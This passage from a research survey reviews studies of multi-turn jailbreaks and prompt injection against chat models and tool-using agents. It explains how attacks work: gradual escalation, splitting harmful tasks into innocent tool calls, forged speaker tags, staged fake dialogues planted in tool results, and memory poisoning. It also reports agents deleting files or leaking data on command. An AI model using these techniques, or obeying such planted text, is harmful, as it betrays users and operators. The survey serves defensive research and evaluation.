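The same calculation gives mixed results for the models Cisco tested. With five independent attempts, the single-request success rates would rise to 10.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 13% for GPT-5.4 and 63% for Gemini 3 Pro. The measured rates in conversations were 11.16%, 24.68% and 73.35%. Extra attempts could therefore explain nearly all of the gap between single requests and conversations for Claude Opus 4.5, but only about half of it for GPT-5.4. This assumes that each of Cisco's attacks gave the attacker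 five chances. Conley and Chang define an attack as an interactive attempt over several turns, but they take the success labels from individual records of attacker and response. If they counted each reply separately, extra attempts would not have inflated their rates.

Song and colleagues' results show how much repetition alone can raise the success rate. They replayed each script up to ten times to a small DeepSeek model, without making the conversations any more gradual. GPT-4o-mini judged 26.6% of the scripts successful on the first attempt and 77.9% successful within ten attempts.

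The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Llama Guard, another automated judge, put the first-attempt rate for the same model at 83.3% instead of 26.6%. Human reviewers checked a sample and agreed with Llama Guard on 77.2% of it and with the GPT judge on only 13.4%. But Llama Guard also marked as harmful 60% of the replies that the reviewers considered harmless.

A lenient judge inflates the measured success rate more for long conversations, because each reply is another chance for a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as successes, and its mistakes are independent, about 18% of harmless ten-reply conversations will contain at least one false success.

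### Taking the attacks apart

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured these effects for five published conversational attacks. They rebuilt each attack from five exchangeable parts:

- The strategy is the overall plan, for example a persona or a series of topics.
- Prompt generation turns the plan into the actual messages.
- Refinement rewrites a message that didn't work.
- The evaluation function judges the replies.
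- The control policy decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop.

They ran the attacks on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. With a generous budget, each attack kept its original settings and could send up to 50 messages. With a tight budget, it could send at most ten, retry each turn at most three times and never start again. They scored the results first with each attack's own judge and then with a stricter rule, under which a success counted only if three judges agreed. The results for GPT-4o show how much each change matters:

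| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Tight budget, own judge | Generous budget, three judges | Tight budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

ActorBreaker lost 34 points with the tight budget, as expected, since it starts again from a new angle whenever it fails. Foot-in-the-Door lost only 7.5 points with the tight budget but 69 under the stricter rule. Crescendo ranked fourth under the original conditions and first with both controls. On GPT-5, the two controls together cut Chain of Attack's success rate from 81.1% to 11.3%.

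When three judges must agree, the success rate can't be higher than it would be with one of them alone, and the rule may discard real successes along with false ones. The last two columns are therefore better for comparing attacks than for estimating how often they work.

Zhang and colleagues then swapped parts of Crescendo, one at a time, for those of the other attacks. Replacing its prompt generation reduced success substantially, while replacing its refinement or control policy had a more moderate effect. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under both controls, write each message after reading the last reply, whereas the other three plan their messages in advance. This suggests that responding to the model matters more than escalating in small steps. Foot-in-the-Door, which escalates in small planned steps, came last on GPT-4o and GPT-5.

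All five attacks are conversations, though, and Zhang and colleagues included no single requests for comparison. Their experiments therefore can't show how much of a conversation's advantage over a single request comes from gradualness and how much from extra attempts. They do show that differences in budgets and judges alone can move a success rate by 30 to 70 points, as much as the gaps that other studies attribute to conversation.

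An attack that combined Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and control policy beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. Against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on, it succeeded 81.13% of the time, compared with 49.69% for Crescendo. The requests and the judge differ from Cisco's, but the result suggests that Cisco's 43.47% for this configuration is not an upper limit. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two exceptions, Crescendo succeeded 30.82% of the time and X-Teaming 3.14%, so the choice between two conversational attacks can change a model's score about tenfold.

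### What earlier turns contribute

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It took successful conversations, removed one earlier exchange at a time and had the model answer the unchanged final message again. The attack then failed in 47.1% of cases. The final message often depended on what came before it, so the number of attempts can't be the whole explanation. Some of these failures may be noise, because a model can answer the same conversation differently when asked twice.

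The order of messages seems to matter too. He et al. found that successful conversations typically began with harmless messages and moved towards harmful ones, while failed ones often became too aggressive early or stayed harmless too long. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, attacks rarely recovered from a refusal in the first two turns. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that a gradual start helps by avoiding an early refusal.

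He and colleagues also come closest to comparing conversations and single requests on equal terms. They tested both on the same goals, although some methods made many more calls to the target model than others. Averaged over three small open-weight models, the best single-turn method succeeded 40.87% of the time. Four conversational methods that follow a fixed procedure, including Crescendo, succeeded between 21.72% and 38.40% of the time. An attacker trained to hold five-turn conversations reached 84.96%. Before training, it reached only 29.01% with the same number of turns, so the training accounts for most of its success.

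The results differ between target models in ways the averages don't show. On gpt-oss-20b, no single-turn method exceeded 5.45%, while two of the fixed procedures reached between 27% and 41%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best single-turn method beat all four fixed procedures. Conversation may help most against models that have learned to refuse harmful requests in a single message.

Other experiments keep the content and change only the format. *M2S* turns multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts, aiming to keep them effective without the work of a conversation. To the extent that this works, the words matter more than their delivery over several turns. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that prompts with identical content can have different outcomes depending on how the attacker structures them. Protection against single-turn attacks did not guarantee protection against multi-turn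 attacks, or vice versa.

### What a budget-matched comparison requires

A fair test has to give every attacker the same number of replies from the model. With ten replies each, four attackers would separate the possible causes:

| How the attacker uses ten replies | What this adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| Sends the same request in ten separate chats | (starting point) |
| Uses ten separate chats, but revises the request after each reply | Learning from refusals |
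| Makes ten direct requests in one chat, revising each time | A shared history |
| Sends ten gradually escalating messages in one chat | Gradualness |

If their success rates were, for example, 30%, 45%, 50% and 70%, gradualness would account for 20 of the 40 points between the first and the last. Comparing the first attacker's rate with its rate on a single attempt would show how much repetition alone contributes.

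Every reply has to count towards the ten, including refusals that the attacker edits out of the chat, because the attacker has still learned from them. Russinovich and colleagues edited out refusals in this way in their manual tests. All four attackers should run on the same model with the same amount of training, and pursue goals not used to select or train the attacks. The Grok results show that the target's settings must also stay the same.

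Experiments should use one definition of success, either a harmful reply at any point or a harmful final reply, because the choice can greatly change the result. In Sheoran and Hao's test, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be at least 31.8% under the first definition and 4.1% under the second. The same judge should score all replies without knowing which attacker obtained them, and human reviewers should check a sample. The judge should also score harmless conversations of the same length to measure how quickly its mistakes add up.

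None of the studies above includes all four attackers. Knowing whether attacks succeed mainly through repetition or through gradualness would affect the choice of defence. If repetition is the main cause, an operator can limit how often a user may retry after a refusal. If gradualness is, the user may never trigger a refusal, and the operator needs a detector that reads the whole conversation.

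## Experiments on agents steered by their own user

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how innocent tool calls can add up to a harmful result. A user wants to destroy a company's only copy of a patent application. He asks the company's file agent to compress the document into a ZIP archive to save space, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and finally to clear out old ZIP files. These are common office requests, and the agent never writes a harmful sentence.

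### When the result is an action

Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* that an operator can often filter harmful text before it reaches anyone, but a tool call may change a system in ways that are hard to reverse. They add that a model may refuse in its reply while still issuing the forbidden call. A judge that reads only the reply would count such a run as a failed attack.

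Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) found in *Helpful to a Fault* that agents sometimes complete the steps of a harmful plan from general knowledge, without calling the tools. A judge that reads the conversation may then make the opposite error and report a success although nothing has changed outside the chat.

Agents also fail to complete harmful tasks because they make technical errors. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, examined 302 runs in which the agent neither refused nor finished a harmful task, and attributed 74% of them to technical problems such as malformed tool calls. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect an agent's limited ability rather than its caution.

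Attackers can also use an agent's tools to hide a harmful request. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that a safety filter readily refuses an instruction to insert a backdated row into an audit log. Its method instead has the agent save the values to a file in one step and read them back in a later one. Writing a date to a file and inserting a row are each harmless in themselves, and no single instruction contains both the operation and the values that make it harmful.

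Attacks designed for chatbots don't necessarily work on agents. X-Teaming, one of the two strongest attacks in Zhang and colleagues' chat experiments, scored only 5.0 out of 100 on GPT-5.1 when Talokar and colleagues gave the model access to tools, while plain single requests scored 24.3.

### Persuasion and tool chains

AgentLAB, the benchmark with the frugal shopping agent, contains 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments. Its attacks run automatically, with language models in three roles. A planner works out how to get the agent to do the task, an attacker writes the messages and revises them after each response, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. In the experiments Jiang and colleagues published in February 2026, GPT-5.1 was both planner and judge, and the attacker was a small Qwen-3 model without safety restraints.

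Two of the benchmark's five attacks come from the user, and the other three from content the agent reads. In "intent hijacking", the attacker uses personas and cover stories to try to persuade the agent, within seven turns, to take on the whole malicious task. In "tool chaining", the planner splits the task into tool calls that each look harmless, and a verifier runs them in the environment to check that they work. The attacker then asks for them one after another, within 20 turns.

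| Agent's model | Persuasion (intent hijacking) | Tool chaining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% |

Chaining succeeded more often than persuasion on every model. The gap was 18 percentage points on Qwen-3 and 46 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant of the six. Persuasion presents the agent with the whole task, so a model with good safety training can recognise it despite the cover story. Chaining requests only tool calls that the agent would make for any honest user, and never presents the task itself. Jiang and colleagues give a similar explanation for Claude's results. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt reduced persuasion's success rate on Claude to 6.9% but chaining's only to 57.9%, which fits this explanation.

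The different turn limits may also explain some of the gap. Success rose with the number of turns allowed, and chaining was allowed nearly three times as many as persuasion. Against Qwen-3, successful attacks took an average of 4.6 turns with persuasion and 8.5 with chaining, but persuasion had to succeed within seven turns. Running both attacks with the same limit would show how much of chaining's advantage comes from splitting the task.

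Jiang and colleagues checked that each task was malicious by confirming that GPT-5.1 consistently refused it when given the whole task at once. With chaining, an agent running on GPT-5.1 carried out 94.6% of its tasks. The contrast is large, but choosing tasks this way guaranteed that GPT-5.1 would refuse the undisguised requests.

The paper wrongly reports an overall success rate of 69.9% for the five attacks on GPT-5.1. The five rates average 60.2%. For the other five models, the overall rate matches the average. The correction makes GPT-5.1 less vulnerable overall than Llama-3.1 (66.5%), not more.

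### One request or several

*HAICOSYSTEM* (2024) compared single messages with longer conversations between simulated malicious users and agents. GPT-4-turbo was more likely to behave unsafely in the longer conversations on two of three collections of jailbreak prompts. The exception was the collection newer than the model.

Li, Yu and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale with MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark of 365 harmful tasks that require a browser, a terminal, a file system, a database or the note-taking service Notion. They took most of the tasks from earlier benchmarks such as *OpenAgentSafety*, which tests agents with real tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote each task as a script of two to seven messages, averaging 3.19.

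The scripts raised the success rate on all six models tested, by 16 points on average. The rate rose from about 45% to 72% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from about 37% to 51% on GPT-5.2, and from about 80% to 89% on DeepSeek-V3.2. Scripts written by Qwen3-Coder also raised the rates, so the effect doesn't depend on Claude writing them.

This comparison avoids the main problem with the chat experiments, where a longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts. Here the attacker follows one script, and a refusal at any turn counts as a refusal for the whole attempt. More turns therefore give the agent more chances to refuse, but the attacks still succeeded more often.

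Splitting the task accounts for only part of the rise, since just 30.4% of the scripts do it. The other 69.6% keep the harmful task whole and hide it, for example by giving a destructive command an innocent name and calling it by that name later. On Claude, hidden tasks succeeded 73.2% of the time and split tasks 69.4%, a difference within the margins of error.

A longer session alone also helps the attacker. In a test with 70 tasks on Claude, Li, Yu and colleagues inserted unrelated simple tasks between the original messages, extending the session to up to ten turns. This raised the attack's success rate, although splitting the harmful task into more steps raised it further. An agent may therefore lose track of a request partly because the context contains so much else.

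### How innocent the steps are

Li, He and colleagues object that individual steps in MT-AgentRisk can still look harmful. When they applied the MT-AgentRisk method to their own environments, their judge found harmful-looking messages in 27.4% of cases. In their method, STAC, only the last tool call in a chain may be harmful. One model plans a chain of two to six calls, a second runs each call and repairs those that fail, and a third writes user messages that would plausibly lead to those calls. When they ran STAC in the same environments, the judge found no harmful-looking messages.

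They built 483 such chains and tested them on eight agents, running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and various Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The average success rate was 91.2%. It exceeded 90% for every agent except Magistral-Small, where it was 77.8%, apparently because that agent sometimes lacked the skill to complete the task.

However, the agents never carried out the opening steps. Each received a prepared history in which it seemed to have cooperated already, and the attacker then had up to three live turns to get the agent to make the final call. Li, He and colleagues argue that a real attacker could forge such a history, for example by taking over an account. An ordinary user would have to lead the agent through every step. AgentLAB's tool chaining adapts STAC to do this, and its success rates of 73% to 96% suggest that a forged history isn't essential.

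The agents would have made most of the final calls without the conversation history. On 390 of the chains, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, and a single message asking for the final goal without any history succeeded 72.8% of the time. Some of the 22-point difference may come from retrying, since the average success rate in the main experiment rose from 80.0% on the first live turn to 91.2% by the third.

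The high rate for single messages is less surprising given what the agent is asked to do. In the patent example, the last message is only a request to clean up ZIP files, and an agent without the earlier history has little reason to object. The clean-up would also do less damage if the original document still existed. The judge scores how close the agent came to making the final call, so a call can count as a success even if it does less harm without the earlier steps.

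In these experiments the attacker also knew everything about the environment, including which files existed. Li, He and colleagues ran a second test with a real file server and a real browser, where the attacker saw only descriptions of the tools and had to discover the rest. On 32 tasks against GPT-4.1, the attack success rate fell to 35.5%. An attacker who improvised without a prepared chain succeeded on 12.5%, so planning the chain still helped, but the difference is about seven tasks.

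Kothamasu and colleagues go further and use parts that don't have to share a conversation. Their benchmark contains 253 harmful tasks, which GPT-4o split into six parts on average. They showed each part on its own to three single-request filters, which labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. If a filter's verdicts on different parts are independent, all six parts of a task get past it about 83% of the time:

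$$0.97^6 \approx 0.83$$

Leading proprietary agents refused most of the tasks when given them whole, but refused far fewer of the parts when the tasks were split up. An attacker can also send each part in a new session, much as Sun and colleagues' attackers spread the parts over several accounts.

### Time to success

STING, the testing system of Talokar and colleagues, records how many plans the attacker has to try before the agent complies. A plain success rate does not distinguish an agent that complies on the first attempt from one that complies on the tenth, though the former agent is more vulnerable. STING uses 44 harmful behaviours from AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark of single requests. Each behaviour is worded in four ways, which makes 176 scenarios.

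For every scenario, Gemini 3 Pro generates a harmless-looking persona and a plan with several phases. In one example, the goal is to publish a fake video of two politicians shaking hands, and the persona is a radio host who wants to reconstruct a moment that his listeners say they heard. The attacker, based on the open-weight model Qwen3-Next, works through the phases in order. After each response, one judge checks for a refusal and another checks whether the phase is complete. The attacker can try up to ten plans with ten turns each, for a maximum of 100 messages.

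If *S* is the number of the first plan that succeeds, the discovery function gives the probability of success within *s* plans. Adding up its values produces a single score, the restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD):

$$\mathrm{Dis}(s) = \Pr(S \le s), \qquad \mathrm{RMJD} = \sum_{s=1}^{10} \mathrm{Dis}(s)$$

Suppose attacks on each of two agents succeed in half of all scenarios within ten plans. If every success comes on the first plan for one agent and on the tenth for the other, their RMJDs are 10 × 0.5 = 5 and 0.5, respectively. But RMJD measures time in plans, so a plan that works after two messages counts the same as one that takes ten.

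Talokar and colleagues also report the AgentHarm score, which runs from 0 to 100. Hand-written rules check whether the agent used the right tools, in the right order and with suitable arguments, and a partly completed task earns partial credit. These are the English results:

| Agent's model | Single request | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
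| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

STING's score is the best that any of its plans achieved, while the single request was tried only once. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gain of 5 points is within the margin of error even with ten plans. The scores of Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2 roughly doubled, and most of that gain appeared with five plans. Sending the identical request ten times would probably not have closed the gap, because most of the agents ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable. Ten rewordings might have narrowed the gap.

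Earlier research on chatbots had found that jailbreaks work better in languages with little training data. To test whether this holds for agents, Talokar and colleagues ran STING on three models in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. For each language, they estimated how likely the next plan was to succeed after all earlier ones had failed, and compared this with English. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu, Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Hindi and Telugu, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference. With 18 comparisons at the 95% level, about one such result would be expected by chance. The models did harmless tasks about equally well in all seven languages, so poorer performance in languages with little training data doesn't explain why those languages weren't consistently easier to attack in.

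Reasoning reduced the scores, as it did for Grok in Cisco's chat tests, but more reasoning did not always reduce them further. GPT-5.1 was safest at medium reasoning effort and slightly less safe at high effort.

### Judges, budgets and baselines

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in three of these experiments, with success rates from 27% to 73%. The benchmarks differ in nearly everything that affects such a number:

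| Benchmark | Size | What counts as success | Attacker's budget | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLAB, user attacks | Part of 644 tasks | GPT-5.1 compares the agent's actions with a known solution | 7 or 20 turns, with revisions | No one-shot attack for these two |
| STING | 176 scenarios from 44 behaviours | Qwen3-Next finds every phase complete; rules give a separate score | 10 plans of 10 turns | One single request; X-Teaming |
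| MT-AgentRisk | 365 tasks | GPT-4.1 finds the task complete | One script of 2 to 7 turns | The same task as one request |
| STAC | 483 chains | GPT-4.1 finds the goal fully achieved | A prepared history, then 3 live turns | One final request; MT-AgentRisk; X-Teaming |

Task difficulty matters at least as much as the method. Claude completed about 45% of the MT-AgentRisk tasks when asked directly, but scored only 16 on AgentHarm's single requests. The baseline for its 72% on MT-AgentRisk was therefore much higher than the baseline for its success rate of about 29% under STING.

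Talokar and colleagues have the best evidence that their judges are accurate. Human reviewers checked 570 refusal verdicts and 260 verdicts on completed phases. At least 98% of the refusals and completed phases the judges reported were real, and the judges found at least 93% of the real ones. For MT-AgentRisk, reviewers looked at about 300 runs that GPT-4.1 had marked as complete and agreed with 93.5% of them, but this check doesn't measure how many successes the judge missed. GPT-4.1 both planned and judged the STAC attacks, and Li, He and colleagues leave human validation to later work. In AgentLAB, GPT-5.1 planned the attacks, judged them and was one of the targets.

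A weak baseline can make a new attack look more effective. X-Teaming reached 61.5% in the STAC comparison, where it could get only one tool call per message and a different judge decided whether it succeeded. In the same comparison, MT-AgentRisk's 53.2% comes from 124 attack sequences, while STAC's 95.1% comes from 390 cases.

For some tests, Li, Yu and colleagues used 100 tasks that they describe as randomly sampled. Claude's rate was 88% on these tasks and 72% on all 365. A random sample of that size would almost never differ this much from the full set, so results from the subset probably don't represent the whole benchmark.

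MT-AgentRisk includes 170 general harmless tasks to check that a defence doesn't make an agent refuse honest users. These tasks are not harmless versions of the attacks. An honest user who deletes ZIP files after making a proper backup would be a harder test, because the agent would have to distinguish him from the man who wants to destroy the patent application.

### Newer models

All the agents in these four experiments ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released successors. The newer runs of MT-AgentRisk use open-weight models. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 84% on six open-weight models without a defence. They counted any final response that wasn't a refusal as a success, so an agent that tried the task and failed would count too. In August 2026, Dai and colleagues used the benchmark to test a defence on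 three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Neither study includes a flagship model from 2026.

The older results don't predict how a flagship model would do. A more capable agent makes fewer technical mistakes and can finish more of the chains it starts, while better safety training may lead it to stop earlier. When Li, Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the two models had nearly the same score on a general capability index, but the attacks succeeded 51% of the time on GPT-5.2 and 79% on Gemini 3 Flash.

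## Experiments on agents steered by the content they read

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an outstanding invoice, and a thief posing as the supplier has emailed the user, mentioning that the firm has changed banks. The email contains no instructions, but the agent may still pay the thief because it is trying to do what the user asked.

This email contains a false fact. Other texts misstate the user's goal or the rules. For example, a note might state that the user now cares more about quality than price, or a remark might state that small payments no longer need approval. Such claims can appear in web pages, tool results and the agent's own stored memories.

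### Changing what a shopping agent buys

AgentLAB, the benchmark with the frugal shopping agent, tests this kind of pressure under the name "objective drifting". The attacker has up to 15 turns to change the agent's goal through the text that it reads while browsing. Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple countermeasure, which repeats the user's request to the agent at every round:

| Agent's model | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds despite repeated request |
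|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% | 0.0% |

Repeating the request more than halved the attack's success rate on GPT-5.1, which suggests that the hostile text works partly by making the original request less prominent. The cost rule is in the system prompt rather than the request, so a reminder of the rule might help even more.

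The high success rates cover direct overrides as well as persuasion, and they don't show that the pressure has to build up. Jiang and colleagues plot success against the number of turns for two of their five attacks, but not for objective drifting, so a single strong review might work as well as a gradual series.

### Leading an agent from one text to the next

Task injection, another attack in the benchmark, keeps the user's task and adds a second one. An unrelated command tends to stand out, so the attacker inserts intermediate steps that each seem to follow from the last.

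In one demonstration, the user asks the agent to read a web page. The attacker wants the agent to invite a stranger to the company's workspace on Slack, a chat service, add him to a channel and then remove him. The page claims that the agent first needs two reference codes from a colleague's inbox. A message in that inbox directs the agent to another page, which reports an error and presents the Slack commands as the fix. Searching an inbox is a small step from reading a page, and following up on what the agent finds there is another small step.

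For comparison, Jiang and colleagues planted a single fixed message telling the agent to put the malicious task first:

| Agent's model | One message | Gradual injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All these rates correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 144, which is probably the number of test cases. If so, GPT-5.1 went from 3 successes to 31, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 59 to 62, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude's zeros don't rule out a small weakness, because a true rate of 2% would produce no successes in 144 cases about 5% of the time.

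Jiang and colleagues conclude that gradual diversion works better than direct injection. But their gradual attacker could also see the agent's reasoning and revise his texts over up to five runs on each case, while the single message never changed. If the single message had five independent tries at its measured success rate, at least one would succeed 99% of the time on GPT-4o and 10% of the time on GPT-5.1. Repetition could therefore explain the whole gain on GPT-4o, but less than half of the gain on GPT-5.1.

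Repeating the user's request helped against objective drifting but hardly changed GPT-5.1's rate here (20.8%). The request doesn't rule out the extra task, so repeating it gives the agent little reason to stop.

The texts in the Slack demonstration also contain forged markers, which make parts of them look like messages from the user or the system. Such markers can raise the success rate even when the attacker plants only one text.

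### A staged conversation in one tool result

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much forged markers contribute. Their attacker can plant text in a tool result but doesn't know the user's request or the agent's instructions. Because he can't hold a real conversation with the agent, he plants a fake one. For each malicious instruction, GPT-4.1 wrote a seven-turn exchange in which a user gives reasons for the action, breaks it into harmless-looking steps and gets an assistant to agree. As with the prepared histories in STAC, the agent reads a record of cooperation that never took place.

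Chang and colleagues planted either a direct command or a dialogue, each as plain text and with forged versions of the tags that tell a model who is speaking. They used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks through tool results. These are the average success rates over six open-weight models:

| Planted text | AgentDojo, plain | AgentDojo, forged tags | InjecAgent, plain | InjecAgent, forged tags |
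|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 5.2% | 32.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Seven-turn dialogue | 20.0% | 39.0% | 7.7% | 52.3% |

The forged tags, which falsely label the speaker, added between 19 and 45 points in every comparison and helped against nearly all the models. The effect of persuasion through a staged conversation in plain text varied widely by model. It added 15 points on AgentDojo, about half of them due to Qwen-3, where success rose from 17.5% to 60.9%. On InjecAgent it did worse than the plain command, mainly because success against Llama-4 fell from 50.1% to 16.6%.

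The forged tags also worked on models whose own tags are secret. Tags copied from an open-weight OpenAI model raised the success rate of a direct command against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%. Forged tags may therefore account for part of the gain that Jiang and colleagues attribute to gradual diversion. The success rate of a single planted message against GPT-4o also differed widely between studies, from 6.4% in Chang and colleagues' test to 62.5% in AgentLAB, which used different wording and a different selection of tasks. How much a gradual attack improves on "one-shot injection" depends heavily on which one-shot message the researchers picked.

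Longer fake dialogues succeeded about as often as shorter ones, but the agent completed fewer of the user's tasks with the longer ones. Qwen-3 completed 80.7% of user tasks without an attack and 27.5% with a seven-turn dialogue and forged tags, a drop many users would notice. Time pressure and threats of social disapproval generally worked better than negotiation.

Chang and colleagues also rewrote human testers' jailbreak conversations from MHJ to fit the new goals. On Qwen-3, the rewritten conversations succeeded nearly as often as the machine-written dialogues (76.3% against 80.5%), but on GLM-4.5 they succeeded much less often (27.5% against 48.1%).

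In a smaller experiment, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested reframing by keeping the requested action the same and changing only its justification. On 20 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the request succeeded 5 times with no justification, 11 times with a promise that the user would get a more complete answer, 12 times with an appeal to authority, and 15 times with text assigning the agent a new role. Rashidi compared each version only with the appeal to authority and reported no significant difference. But the same test gives *p* ≈ 0.004 when comparing the bare request with the new role, so the framing probably did matter.

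The task the agent was already doing also seems to matter. An agent looking for a financial report to summarise sent it to a supposed regulator, but no agent added a hidden recipient to a thank-you email. Rashidi suggests that an injected action succeeds more easily when it resembles a natural next step. This suggestion came from looking at the results afterwards, and the experiment didn't deliberately vary how natural the action was. If it is right, it would explain why an attacker inserts intermediate steps, which bring the agent to a point where the malicious action is the natural next step.

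### What counts as a turn

In AgentLAB, task injection succeeds more often when the attacker has more turns. On GPT-4o, the rate rises from zero with no turns to about 80% with five, and on Qwen-3 it levels off near 90% after three. Rashidi, on the other hand, found that the number of turns made no difference. With limits of three, five and seven turns, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 60%, 60% and 65% of the time when the hostile text was in the first tool result. (A chart in the paper gives 10% for the limit of three, but the results table and the running text both give 60%.)

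Success depended instead on which tool result contained the hostile text. Each position had 20 runs:

| Position of the hostile result | Agent got that far | Agent obeyed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Rashidi splits the success rate into two factors:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{agent reads the text}) \times P(\text{agent obeys} \mid \text{it reads the text})$$

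For the second position, this is 7/20 × 4/7 = 20%. Most of the fall comes from the first factor, because the agent usually answered the user before reaching the hostile text. For example, when asked about the week's meetings, it checked the calendar and replied without opening the contact list that contained the attacker's text.

Agents that got far enough also obeyed less often at later positions, with rates of 67%, 57% and 29%. Rashidi hypothesizes that earlier harmless results give the agent a firmer idea of its task. However, the decline could be due to chance, because there were only seven runs at each of the later positions. No task needed more than three tools, so results from the last two positions are weak evidence of how agents behave on long jobs.

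The two findings are compatible because the researchers count different things. Rashidi limits the number of steps the agent may take, and uses one hostile text with fixed wording. An agent that finishes after one step leaves the remaining steps unused. AgentLAB limits the number of turns the attacker gets, and each turn is another chance to attack. It isn't entirely clear what counts as a turn in task injection. The published algorithm starts the agent afresh up to five times, which is also the turn limit, so the rising curve may partly reflect repeated attempts. Chang and colleagues vary the length of a fake dialogue that arrives all at once, so the attacker can't react to the agent.

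The attacks also differ in how the agent reaches the later texts. In Rashidi's experiment, a text in the second tool's result has no effect unless the user's task leads the agent there. In the Slack demonstration, text on the page directs the agent to the inbox, and text in the inbox directs it to the next page. If the first text works, the agent will probably read the second, which removes the main obstacle to Rashidi's later injections, that the agent might never reach them.

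Rashidi's results suggest that planting more hostile texts would help an attacker. Twelve tasks were vulnerable to text in the first result, but 15 were vulnerable to text in at least one position. An attacker who planted the text in every result might therefore succeed on 75% of tasks instead of 60%. To test this, researchers could fix the agent's step limit and plant the same text in one, two or three results, first without rewriting and then with it.

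Rashidi recommends sanitising the first tool result, which means removing anything that looks like an instruction, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks (67%) came from that result. That share applies only if attackers use all positions equally often. An attacker who knew about the defence would use the later positions, where 5 of the 20 tasks were still vulnerable. Those five include three of the four tasks in which the attacker tried to get the agent to send files to an outsider. An agent that reads fifty pages for a research task would also read nearly all of its untrusted text after the first result.

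The same attack never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5. But in 9 of the 20 runs with text in the first result, the agent answered without calling any tool, so it never saw the text. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not obey the text. Rashidi warns against treating the zero success rate as a general measure of security, because an agent that avoids its tools is also less useful.

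### Memory that outlasts the session

Many agents save notes from one session and retrieve the relevant ones in later sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false note, which can affect later sessions in which the agent reads no other hostile content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection in AgentLAB, but memory poisoning succeeded against it in 38.8% of cases. The attack's success rate was 34.6% on Llama-3.1, 48.0% on Qwen-3, 51.3% on GPT-5.1, 63.3% on GPT-4o and 67.3% on Gemini 3 Flash.

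Jiang and colleagues' attacker writes statements of at most 15 words that look like the user's preferences, and hides them in emails, code comments or product descriptions. A judge model rates how innocent each statement looks, and the attacker rewrites those that score below 3.5 out of 5. In the demonstration, three statements suggest that the user likes automated uploads and keeps private files apart from those meant for publication. Later, the user asks the agent to post each line of a text file online. The agent retrieves the statements and posts every line without checking, including a social security number.

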